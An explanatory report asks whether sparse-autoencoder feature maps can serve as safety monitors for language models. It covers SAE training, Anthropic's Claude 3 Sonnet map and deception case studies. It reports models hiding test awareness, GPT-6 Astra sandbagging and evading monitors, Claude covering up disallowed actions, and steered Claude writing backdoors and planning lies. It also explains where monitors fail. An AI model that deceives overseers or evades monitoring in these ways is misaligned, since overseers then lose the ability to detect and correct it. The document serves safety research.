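# Can feature maps of large language models be used to monitor their internal states for safety?

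## What a feature map is and what a safety monitor has to do

A feature map is a catalogue of the concepts that seem to be at work inside a large language model. To make one, researchers record the model's internal activity over a large body of text and train a second, much smaller network to break that activity into recurring parts called features. Each feature appears to stand for one concept, such as a particular bridge, a coding error or deception. The best-known map, which the AI company Anthropic published in May 2024, covers a single layer of its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Some of its features seemed to concern lying, security holes in code and dangerous substances, which suggested a use in safety. If a model has a recognisable internal pattern for deception, perhaps a detector could watch for it. Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, describes the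 plan as splitting the activity into basic components, then using them to identify deception and other misbehaviour. It estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time people work on this.

### From text to activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the vector. Researchers call the vector that accumulates these updates the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one and repeats the process.

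An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. A model with 40 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation produces 40,000 activations for a text of 1,000 tokens, or about 160 million numbers, none of them labeled.

Studying neurons (the single units of a network) one at a time to find out what each responds to has mostly been disappointing, because networks often seem to pack many unrelated concepts into one neuron. The Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's index of its interpretability papers, lists this puzzle as the starting point of its work on toy models. Feature maps rest on two hypotheses about how networks represent concepts.

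One hypothesis is that a concept corresponds to a direction. An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and moving the point in one particular direction would mean "more about cats", whatever else the text is about. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives an example with only three neurons. If the model's activations on many passages about cats average [0.8, 0, 0.35], that list defines a cat direction. To score a new activation, we multiply each of its numbers by the matching number in the direction and add the products. An activation of [0.7, 0.1, 0.3] scores 0.67 and [0, 0.9, 0.1] scores 0.04, so the first probably comes from a passage about cats.

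This is nearly a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one property directly from activations. A true linear probe is trained on labelled examples with and without the property to find the direction that best separates them. Researchers can also use directions to intervene. In steering, they raise or lower the model's activity along a direction while the model runs and watch how its behaviour changes. Clamping holds a feature at one chosen value throughout the run.

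The other hypothesis, superposition, explains how a model could have more concepts than dimensions. Write an activation as a sum

a = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each d is the direction of one concept, with length 1, and each f is how strongly that concept is present. Scoring the activation against direction dⱼ gives

a · dⱼ = fⱼ + Σ fᵢ (dᵢ · dⱼ), summed over every other concept i.

The first term is the signal and the rest is interference. If all the directions were perpendicular, the interference would be zero, but a space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 perpendicular directions, though it has room for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Two directions picked at random typically have a dot product of about 1/64. With 50 other concepts present at strength 1, the interference is roughly 0.11 against a signal of 1, which is tolerable. With 100,000 present, it would be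 about 5, far more than the signal. So superposition works only if few of the concepts are present at once. Researchers rely on this sparsity when they extract a feature map with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few features out of very many.

A probe can find only what its maker thought to look for and could provide examples of. An SAE needs no labels, so in principle its map could contain a warning sign that nobody anticipated. But its features are also unlabeled, so someone has to work out what each one means.

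Superposition itself is in dispute. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that the field had misread its classic evidence that models pack concepts into neurons arbitrarily. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, he estimated that roughly 90% of the units he counted had one main job. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi collected reactions ranging from comparisons with the field's most famous papers to indifference from interpretability researchers, and judged the work solid but in some ways overstated. If Cammarata is right, investigators could read many concepts directly from neurons, which would weaken the case for training a separate map. They would still have to test a neuron with one main job before using it as an alarm.

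In 2023 researchers extracted features from an artificially simple model with one layer and 512 neurons, and hopes rose quickly. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that by mid-2024 SAEs worked on models with billions of parameters, including Claude 3 Sonnet. Astral Codex Ten describes the disappointments that followed: different teams mapped the same model and got different results, features proved vaguer than their names, and attempts at lie detection generally failed to beat simpler methods. In December 2025 *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Smith and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, announced a turn from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems with measurable results. By 2026 the laboratories were using features as one tool among several, and Anthropic's team had shifted towards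 near-term safety work.

### Monitoring and auditing are different jobs

A monitor is a detector that runs on a model's live traffic and raises an alarm. An audit is a slower investigation in which people look for hidden problems in one model, before its release or after an incident. Both can use the same feature map, and people can easily mistake success at one for success at the other.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and looks for signs of misalignment in all the tool-using work the model does for customers, at "significant compute cost", according to its *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the equivalent system inside the company pages staff who can stop a job. OpenAI says this internal monitoring covers the full record of what the model does, including its written reasoning. A monitor built on activations would have to do the same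 kind of work, judging every request users send against a threshold set in advance, while using little compute.

Auditors have an easier task than monitors in most respects, because they can spend weeks on a single transcript and discard most of the leads they follow. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and that investigations of such cases often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. A feature that also responds to much unrelated text can still help an investigator, who will check the surrounding evidence before believing it. The same feature would be close to useless as an alarm on millions of requests.

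### What internal readings add to written reasoning

The easiest way to monitor a model is to read its outputs and watch its actions. Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Both are black-box methods. White-box monitoring inspects the model's activations, which takes more work but is worth doing because a model may compute things that it never writes down.

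There is some evidence that a model's activations can reveal things its visible reasoning and behaviour do not. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic put it in a staged scenario where it could blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. The model refused on ethical grounds, and its visible reasoning didn't mention a test. Anthropic also examined its activations with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of language models that turn an activation into a text description and the description back into an activation. The descriptions included "safety evaluation context". The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that the NLA showed recognition of a test at rates above 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, while the model's stated recognition stayed near zero in most of the 16. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes an early version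 of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which internal representations of concealment were active while the behaviour looked harmless.

These readings can be wrong, because Anthropic trains an NLA to rebuild the activation accurately, and a description can help do that without being true in every detail. Still, the gap between what the model writes and what its activations suggest is too consistent to dismiss easily.

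A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, whether or not the model states it, and it is increasing. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which by Anthropic's account makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about how they were being graded respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the model's idea of what the test is for helps explain this difference. If so, testers need to know what that idea is, and the model may not write it down.

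### Why written reasoning is becoming less dependable

In mid-2025 several OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, signed a paper that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" means of oversight, as Gizmodo recalled when Astra appeared. The evidence since then has mostly supported the view that it is fragile.

Newer models may need written reasoning less. In December 2026 Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This is a concern because a monitor that reads the chain of thought can catch a plan only if some of the plan is written there.

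A model may also control what it writes. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI calls this a "substantial decrease" in monitorability in the system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. In November, the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was even better at evasion in some tests, according to its OpenAI system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

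OpenAI is fairly open about the limits of these results. They come largely from tests in which someone told the model to hide, so they show that Astra *can* evade a reader of its reasoning but are much weaker evidence of how often it does so unprompted. OpenAI saw no sign of coded messages inside innocent-looking reasoning, and on its alignment tests Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol.

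Developers can also accidentally make the chain of thought less reliable. If training rewards or penalises what a model writes there, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing its behaviour. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research argues that such incidents give a misleading picture of current models, and that later models could inherit the habit if developers begin their training with the affected reasoning. Redwood adds that Anthropic's risk report does not currently rely much on the chain of thought.

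This makes a working tool for reading activations more valuable, but it isn't evidence that reading activations works. OpenAI itself concludes that the field needs ways of auditing alignment that go beyond the chain of thought.

### The questions a tool has to answer

A safety monitor has to detect whether the model is in a particular state, such as deceiving its user. A feature that researchers have named "deception" might respond to a model deceiving its user, to a novel about a con man, or to a user's question about fraud law, because all three involve the concept, but only the first is a reason for alarm.

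Finding a state in a model's activations does not show that it affects behaviour. Information can be present in an activation without the model using it, and Barez and colleagues warn that researchers need to be careful about what they conclude from its presence. Researchers can test for an effect by changing the state and observing what the model does. OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research ran this kind of test on written reasoning, as The Decoder describes. Removing statements of test awareness from a model's chain of thought increased covert misbehaviour, and adding them reduced it. Steering allows the same kind of experiment on an internal state.

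Researchers can't easily measure whether a monitor will raise an alarm when it should, because the cases that matter most are rare and may never have happened yet. They therefore practise on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. A monitor that does well on these may still fail on cases that are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data used to train or tune it, and a real deception may be such a case. The absence of alarms also proves little. When OpenAI revised the Astra system card six days after release, it added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

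A monitor's false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and even a low rate can make the monitor impractical when harmful cases are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 90% of those with a false positive rate of 1%. Out of a million requests, it flags 90 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is genuine. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000. An investigator who ran the detector at the original 1% rate over 500 transcripts from a single incident would have only about five false alarms to read.

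## Extracting a feature map from one layer

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic made its feature map of Claude 3 Sonnet by saving activations from one layer and training an SAE on them.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The team first multiplied every activation by the same number, chosen so that the average squared length of an activation equals its number of dimensions. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a paper on Google DeepMind's maps of its open Gemma 3 models, explains that without rescaling, training settings that suit one layer may fail at another, because raw lengths can differ between layers by orders of magnitude.

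The SAE then encodes the activation, which means computing a strength for every feature in the dictionary:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · a + bᵢ)

Here a is the rescaled activation and fᵢ is the strength of feature i. The vector eᵢ holds that feature's encoder weights, and the number bᵢ is its bias. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so a feature with a negative score is off.

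Next the SAE decodes, by adding up the feature directions in proportion to their strengths:

â = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

Here â is the rebuilt activation, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, F is the number of features in the dictionary, and c is a fixed vector that the SAE adds to every reconstruction. Apart from c, this is the sum that the superposition hypothesis proposes.

Training adjusts all the weights, biases and directions, a little at a time, to lower the average of this loss over the saved activations:

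loss = |a − â|² + λ(f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + … + f_F|d_F|)

The first term is the squared error and the second is the sparsity penalty, where λ sets how much the penalty counts and |dᵢ| is the length of direction i. Without those lengths, an SAE could halve the penalty by halving all its strengths and doubling the length of every direction, and it would still rebuild the same activation. Many teams instead prevent this by keeping every direction at length 1.

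The sum of the features' strengths, known as the L1 penalty, is a substitute for the number of active features, which would be more natural to penalise. Barez and colleagues point out that this number changes only in jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and the training procedure cannot use it to reduce the number. The sum changes smoothly, but penalising it also distorts the strengths, as a small example shows.

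### A worked example

In this example, activations have two dimensions and the dictionary has three directions of length 1: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation to rebuild is (1.2, 1.6), which is twice the third direction. We set λ to 0.2 and c to zero.

| Active features | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Sum of strengths | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third at 1.9 | (1.14, 1.52) | 0.01 | 1.9 | 0.39 |
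| Third at 2.0 | (1.2, 1.6) | 0 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| First at 1.2, second at 1.6 | (1.2, 1.6) | 0 | 2.8 | 0.56 |

The first two directions rebuild the activation perfectly, but their strengths add up to 2.8, against 1.9 for the third direction alone. Using the third direction instead lowers the penalty by 0.18 and raises the error by 0.01. This is how the penalty pushes the SAE towards explanations with few features.

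However, the loss is lowest at a strength of 1.9, slightly below the true strength of 2. If a single direction is present at true strength t, the loss is (t − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = t − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the SAE's estimate is therefore 0.1 too low. A feature with a true strength of 0.3 would come out at 0.2, and one at 0.1 or below would disappear. Researchers call this shrinkage. Weak features lose the largest share of their strength, which makes weak signs of trouble harder to detect.

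The example also shows why the encoder needs its own weights. Scoring the activation directly against the three directions gives 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, so all three features would be active. If the first feature's encoder weights are (1, −0.75) instead, its score is 0 on this activation and still 1 on (1, 0).

The preference for few features can also lead an SAE to merge separate features. Suppose the first direction stood for lying and the second for contract law, and the model was representing both at once. An SAE could get a lower loss by using one combined direction, which would leave both original features inactive. Researchers have seen SAEs learn such combinations in toy models, but whether this also happens in real models is an open problem, according to McDougall and colleagues.

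### What Anthropic extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic mapped the version of Claude 3 Sonnet that its customers were using at the time. The team took activations from the residual stream halfway through the model. Vectors there are smaller than those inside the model's layers, so an SAE takes less compute to train and run. The residual stream also adds up the output of all earlier layers, so a concept spread over several of them should be less of a problem. The team chose the middle of the model because it expected to find abstract concepts there. At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, hoping to find many features before the model specialises in predicting the next token.

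The Claude map was trained on text similar to what the model had seen in its own early training. This text included no images and no conversations in the format that Claude uses with its customers. Some features still responded to images and chat prompts, which Templeton and colleagues took as a good sign. Features learned from novels and web pages may carry over to chats, but the map could not learn features for things that happen only in chats, which a monitor of an AI assistant would need to cover.

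The team trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. All three reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, meaning that their squared error was at most 35% of the error from guessing the average activation every time. The unexplained variance limits any safety use, because it could contain a warning sign.

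The team called a feature dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary were dead, compared with 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. That left about 1.0 million, 2.7 million and 11.7 million live features, respectively.

Making the map larger added live features, but at a falling rate. The middle dictionary had 3.1 million more places than the smallest, and a little over half of those yielded a live feature. The largest had 29.4 million more places than the middle one, and fewer than a third of those yielded a live feature. Overall, the largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live features.

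A few of the dead features may have just been rare. A feature for something that occurs once in 100 million tokens would usually not activate in a sample of 10 million, and some of the behaviour that interests safety researchers could be that rare. Papers also define dead features differently. Barez and colleagues give the example of a 0.01% cut-off, under which any feature active on fewer than one token in 10,000 counts as dead. Shares of dead features can't be compared directly between papers that use different cut-offs.

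### How scaling laws set the size and length of training

The compute needed to train an SAE grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. With a fixed amount of compute, a team can train a large SAE briefly or a smaller one for longer. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with many combinations of feature count and step count, and recorded which gave the lowest loss for each amount of compute.

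The results approximately followed power laws, with each doubling of the budget cutting the loss by about the same percentage. The best number of features and the best number of steps both grew with the budget, but the number of features grew somewhat faster. The team used these trends to decide how long to train the 34-million-feature SAE. The best learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment during training, fell predictably as the budget grew, and the team extended that trend to the large runs.

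Gao and colleagues instead measured how many tokens an SAE needs before it stops improving. On GPT-4, this number grew roughly as the number of features to the power 0.65. Doubling the number of features would therefore take about 1.6 times as many tokens and about three times as much compute. They also found that larger language models need SAEs with more features to reach the same error with the same number of active features.

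A scaling law predicts the loss, but a low loss doesn't guarantee a useful dictionary. Dead features add nothing to the error or the penalty, so the loss doesn't directly show when most of a dictionary is unused. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature, by having a direction for each possible activation, and we would learn nothing about the model from it. Templeton and colleagues found that dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable features, but they had little confidence that their loss was the best guide.

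### Removing the shrinkage

Later SAEs mostly avoid the L1 penalty. Gao and colleagues use a method called TopK, which keeps the k highest-scoring features for each token and sets the rest to zero. Since this guarantees sparsity, the loss is just the squared error:

loss = |a − â|²

In the worked example with k = 1, the third feature comes out at its true strength of 2.0, because a lower value would not reduce the loss.

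To test for shrinkage in real models, Gao and colleagues took trained SAEs, kept the feature directions and the choice of active features fixed, and searched for the strengths that best rebuilt each activation. In SAEs trained with the L1 penalty, the encoder's strengths were lower on average than the best ones, but in TopK SAEs they weren't. Correcting the strengths closed only part of the gap in quality between the two types, so the L1 SAEs had other faults besides shrinkage.

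The main alternative is JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold:

fᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise

Here zᵢ is the feature's score before the threshold and θᵢ is the threshold, which the SAE learns during training. The penalty is λ times the number of active features. In the worked example, the penalty is λ for using the third direction at any strength and 2λ for using the first two. The missing slope is a problem again, so researchers substitute an approximate slope during training. Gemma Scope 2 uses a different penalty, which grows as the number of active features moves away from a chosen target.

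These differences affect how a monitor would behave. TopK keeps the same number of features, k, active on every token, however complicated the text. A deception feature at moderate strength might therefore appear on one token and vanish on the next because k other features scored higher. JumpReLU activates a feature when its score passes a threshold, regardless of the other features' scores. A variant called BatchTopK fixes the total number of active features across a batch of tokens during training, then applies a single fixed threshold when the finished map is used. Barez and colleagues report that JumpReLU reconstructs activations best for a given number of active features but needs the most tuning, while TopK is the practical choice for a team with little computing power.

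### Why features die, and how far the fixes go

A feature that is off for a given token has no effect on the loss. With ReLU, its slope is also zero, so training on that token can't improve it. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that a feature that is off for every token stays off. Early remedies periodically reset these dead features or gave them an artificial training signal.

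OpenAI's remedy starts each feature with encoder weights that match its direction, and adds a term to the loss that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features were dead without a remedy. With both changes, only 7% were dead in a GPT-4 dictionary of 16 million features, which was trained on 40 billion tokens. That left about 15 million live features, more than Anthropic got from a dictionary about twice the size.

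This is a large improvement in how much of the dictionary is used. However, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cautions that it doesn't show that the extra live features stand for anything in the model. Gao and colleagues said that many of the randomly sampled activations, especially from GPT-4, did not yet fit a single concept. They had also cut their training text into pieces of only 64 tokens, which they thought might be too short for GPT-4's most interesting behaviour, and which are certainly too short to capture a model deceiving a user over a long conversation.

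The remedy works better on some models than others. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied one recipe, including the extra loss term, to two models. Almost no features died on GPT-2, a small language model, but 72% did on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins. The paper traces the difference to a few dimensions with extreme values, which prevent many features from scoring high enough to activate from the start.

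*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) tested whether a larger dictionary helps by training SAEs on one layer of Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. With about 16,000 features, 77.4% were dead. Tripling the dictionary raised this to 89.4%, so the number of live features rose only from roughly 3,700 to 5,200. The paper then returned to the smaller dictionary and scored features by the angle between vectors, ignoring the length of the activation. Only 28.2% were dead, leaving nearly 12,000 live features. For this layer, the scoring rule mattered far more than the size. However, these SAEs trained on only 50 million tokens, compared with OpenAI's 40 billion, and longer training might narrow the difference.

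*Aligned Training* (2026) reports that constraining training keeps almost all features from dying, without resets or extra loss terms. Its experiments used two small models and dictionaries of up to 65,000 features, so the result may not hold for dictionaries with tens of millions.

### The maps that outsiders can use

Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary, so outside researchers could not run their own tests on its activations. They now have maps of several open models. Google DeepMind (2024) released Gemma Scope in July 2024, with more than 400 SAEs and over 30 million features, many of which probably overlap. Gemma Scope 2 later covered the newer Gemma 3 models. In May 2026, *Qwen-Scope* (2026) described maps of seven Qwen models. A month later, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) described another set for three Qwen3 models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*,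 and promised to release the code and weights in the following months.

| Source | Models | Layers | Largest dictionary | Sparsity method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | One | 34 million | L1 penalty |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | One | 16 million | TopK |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270 million to 27 billion parameters | All | 1 million at four layers, 256,000 elsewhere | JumpReLU |
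| *Qwen-Scope* | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | All | 128,000 | TopK |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters | All for the two smaller models, nine for the largest | 65,000 for the 1.7-billion model | JumpReLU |

The open maps cover many more layers than the 2024 map of Claude, but each dictionary is much smaller. They are good for testing methods. A dictionary of tens of millions of features, if available, would probably be better for finding a rare and specific concept.

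Gemma Scope 2 also addresses the lack of conversations in the training data. It first trained each SAE on ordinary text, then continued training on answers that the chat version of the same Gemma model gave to prompts from two public collections. It started from the existing features because earlier work at Google had found that most of them carry over from the ordinary model to the chat version. In *Qwen-Scope*, only the maps of the 27-billion-parameter model come from a version trained to follow instructions. He et al. mapped instruction-trained models throughout, but they trained the SAEs on educational web pages, so their data lacks conversations much as Anthropic's did in 2024.

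These maps are hard to rank by their published scores because a few enormous activations can account for much of the total variance. An SAE that reconstructs those activations well will score well even if it reconstructs little else. For example, if they account for 60% of the variance and an SAE reconstructs them perfectly, it can explain 65% of the total while explaining only an eighth of the rest. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore calculates two figures for each of 44 released SAEs, one for the total variance and one for the content without the massive activations.

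Even a fair score for rebuilding wouldn't tell us whether the features are useful. When Anthropic tried a different penalty to reduce shrinkage, the standard measures improved but the features became harder to interpret, for reasons the team couldn't explain. Barez and colleagues find that better rebuilding at a given sparsity doesn't reliably lead to better results on practical tasks. McDougall and colleagues write that there is still no agreed measure of a good SAE, and that they are now more excited about trying existing types on real problems than about inventing new ones.

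## Finding the safety-relevant features and checking what they mean

Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 12 million live features. They had no labels, and there were far too many for anyone to read through, so the team had to search for the ones relevant to safety and then work out what they represented.

### Searching with contrasting prompts

To find a feature for a concept, Templeton and colleagues usually began by writing a short prompt about it and listing the features most active on one of the prompt's tokens. The top five for the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge" included one for the bridge itself, one for the word "bridge" in several languages, and one for the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

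A single prompt also activates features for grammar, punctuation and particular words. To remove these, the team ran several prompts on the same concept, kept the features active on all of them, and discarded any that were also active on a contrasting prompt. For example, someone looking for a flattery feature could write three gushing compliments on different subjects and one plain, factual reply. If all four texts end in an exclamation mark, a feature for exclamation marks will be active on the factual reply too, and the filter will remove it. Claude models wrote some of the team's prompts, including some on the theme of "AIs pretending to be good".

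To find features for insecure code, the team trained a linear classifier on the feature strengths for a small set of secure and vulnerable programs, then looked for the features that best told the two kinds apart. The team found other features by looking at the neighbours of a known one, since features whose directions lie close together usually have related meanings.

The team also ranked features by attribution, an estimate of how much each one pushes the model towards one next word over another:

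attributionᵢ = fᵢ (dᵢ · g)

As before, fᵢ is the feature's strength and dᵢ its direction. The vector g is a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the activation would most raise the first word's score relative to the second's. When a user asked how to synthesise methamphetamine, the feature that contributed most to the word "cannot" in Claude's reply was one for harm in general. It was also active on texts about credit-card theft, slurs and violence.

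Attribution is useful because strong activity is a poor guide to a feature's influence on the output. In one test, Claude had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The answer is Sacramento, because he played for the Los Angeles Lakers, in California. The team switched off the active features one at a time and found that the Lakers feature was among the five with the largest effect on the answer, though it ranked only 70th by activity. On this prompt and one other, the effect of switching a feature off had a correlation of about 0.12 with the feature's activity and about 0.81 with its attribution. An investigator who reads only the most active features can therefore miss the ones that produce the answer.

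To label a feature, the team searched two public text collections for the texts that activated it most, and a Claude model usually wrote a short description. These labels made every kind of search more effective. But the collections contained none of Claude's own conversations, so a label mostly describes how a feature behaves on forum posts, web pages and film dialogue.

### The catalogue for Claude 3 Sonnet

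The paper's appendix lists about 90 features in 11 groups, ranging from gender stereotypes to weapons of mass destruction. The team also raised the activation of some of the main features and recorded what Claude did.

| Feature | Texts or images that activate it | Claude's behaviour with the feature raised |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Security vulnerabilities, and pictures of people bypassing security measures | Wrote a program that writes past the end of its allotted memory |
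| Backdoors | Discussions of backdoors in code, and pictures of hidden cameras | Wrote a backdoor that opens a port and accepts outside input |
| Sycophantic praise | Extravagant compliments | Called a user a genius for "inventing" an old proverb |
| Secrecy | Covert operations and things done in the shadows | Planned in its private notes to lie to the user |
| Scam emails | Scam and spam messages | Wrote an email asking a stranger for $1 million, after refusing without steering |

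Other features in the catalogue have more alarming names. In AI safety, a treacherous turn happens when an AI that has behaved well because it was too weak to do otherwise acts against its makers. The feature with that name is most active on texts about a company that changes its behaviour after an acquisition, a platform that introduces advertising once it dominates its market, and a prosecutor who may break a promise. The appendix labels it more plainly as people exposing their true goals after a triggering event. The feature for biding time and hiding strength is most active on stories of people waiting for revenge. Several features concern biological weapons, and their labels mostly begin with words like "discussion of" or "mentions of".

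Most of these features represent subjects. A feature for discussions of biological weapons could help a monitor pick out conversations worth a closer look, but it would also be active when a student asks about the history of arms control.

The catalogue is also incomplete. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a blog post, checks whether the 22 features in the appendix from the smallest dictionary have related entries from the largest. Only seven do. The post cites this as evidence that SAEs don't find a consistent set of features. A reader replied that the appendix was never meant to be exhaustive, and bet that a search of the full map would find at least some of the missing features. This objection to the tally seems right to me, since a feature can be in the map without being in the appendix.

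### Checking a label for specificity

A label is a guess based on a feature's strongest examples. Templeton and colleagues tested some of these guesses by measuring specificity, which they define as how reliably the concept is present when the feature is active. (Statisticians call this precision and use "specificity" for something else.) Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, read about 1,000 activations of each feature and scored how well the label fitted the text:

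- 0: the label is irrelevant to the whole passage.
- 1: the label is only vaguely related, or relates to a distant part of the passage.
- 2: the label is loosely related to the activating text, or relates to text near it.
- 3: the label cleanly identifies the activating text.

The team reported these scores in detail for four features: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. The labels fitted strong activations very well and weaker ones less well. For example, the bridge feature was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks, and the transport feature on mechanics' instructions about which holes to put parts through. The team chose these four features because their meanings were straightforward, and none bears on safety. A concept such as deception is harder to score, because the scorer has to judge what a speaker knows and intends.

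Weak activations are also far more common than strong ones. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that Claude 3 Opus rated text at the Golden Gate Bridge feature's median activation as irrelevant to the bridge. The post estimates that the label fits fewer than 10% of the feature's activations, based on reading Anthropic's graph by eye.

Templeton and colleagues were less worried about this, because the strongest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour, and setting very weak ones to zero can improve specificity while making reconstruction only slightly worse. A monitor could likewise raise an alarm only above a high threshold. But according to the blog post, a low threshold for the code-error feature would give too many false alarms, and a high one would miss real errors. We can't choose the threshold from the top examples, because they show only the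 strongest activations.

### Checking a label by steering

If a feature really stands for a concept, then changing its strength should change the model's behaviour accordingly. To clamp a feature, the team splits each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the reconstruction error, sets the feature to the chosen value v in the reconstruction, and adds the error back unchanged. The new activation is

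a′ = a + (v − fᵢ) dᵢ

where dᵢ has length 1. If a feature is off and its highest strength on the training data was 4, clamping it at five times its maximum adds 20 units of its direction. The team does this at every token and lets the later layers run as usual.

The code-error feature passed the most thorough version of this check. It was active on a misspelled variable name in Python and on similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It was also active on division by zero and on invalid inputs, so it detected more than typos. When the feature was set to three times its maximum, Claude predicted an error message for a correct program. When it was set to minus five times its maximum, Claude predicted the output that a faulty program would have given without the bug.

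These experiments set features to strengths that the model does not normally reach. Templeton and colleagues report that interesting results typically require values outside the range they observed on the training data, perhaps because related features are usually active together and steering changes only one. At extreme values, such as 100 times the maximum, the model tends to produce nonsense. Steering therefore shows what a feature's direction can do outside its normal range, but is weaker evidence about what the feature does at its ordinary strength.

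When the team raised a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum activation, for example, Claude alternated between writing racist abuse and condemning itself for it. They stressed that this does not mean Claude would say such things in normal use.

### The request to forget a word

The paper's one case study of detecting deception used a simple prompt in which the user asks Claude to forget a word. Claude can't do this, because the word remains in the conversation and the model can still use it to compute every later token. Without steering, Claude claims to have forgotten the word anyway.

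Templeton and colleagues looked at which features were active just before Claude's final reply. They noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas, whose top examples included a character in "a terrible quandary". When they clamped this feature at twice its maximum before the reply, Claude revealed the word and explained that it cannot forget information. Raising a different feature, for openness and honesty, also produced an accurate answer.

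This result is encouraging because the team was not looking for a conflict feature. They found it while reading the list of active features, and changing the feature corrected a false statement. Claude could evidently produce the truthful answer, though it did not do so by default.

The case is much weaker as a model for a lie detector, because it concerns one prompt and the conflict feature has many innocent uses. Its neighbours in the map concern trade-offs, opposing legal principles, reluctance and guilt, so an alarm based on it might well go off when a user is torn between two job offers. Stronger activation also does not mean more deception, since the feature was active when Claude gave the false answer and raising it further made Claude honest. Researchers would have to lower the feature and see whether the answer changed to find out whether it contributed to the false answer.

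### The case for features over probes

Researchers could have looked for deception with linear probes, without training an SAE at all. Templeton and colleagues give two reasons for preferring features.

A team only has to train an SAE once and can then often find the right feature with a prompt or two, whereas each new probe usually needs its own labelled examples.

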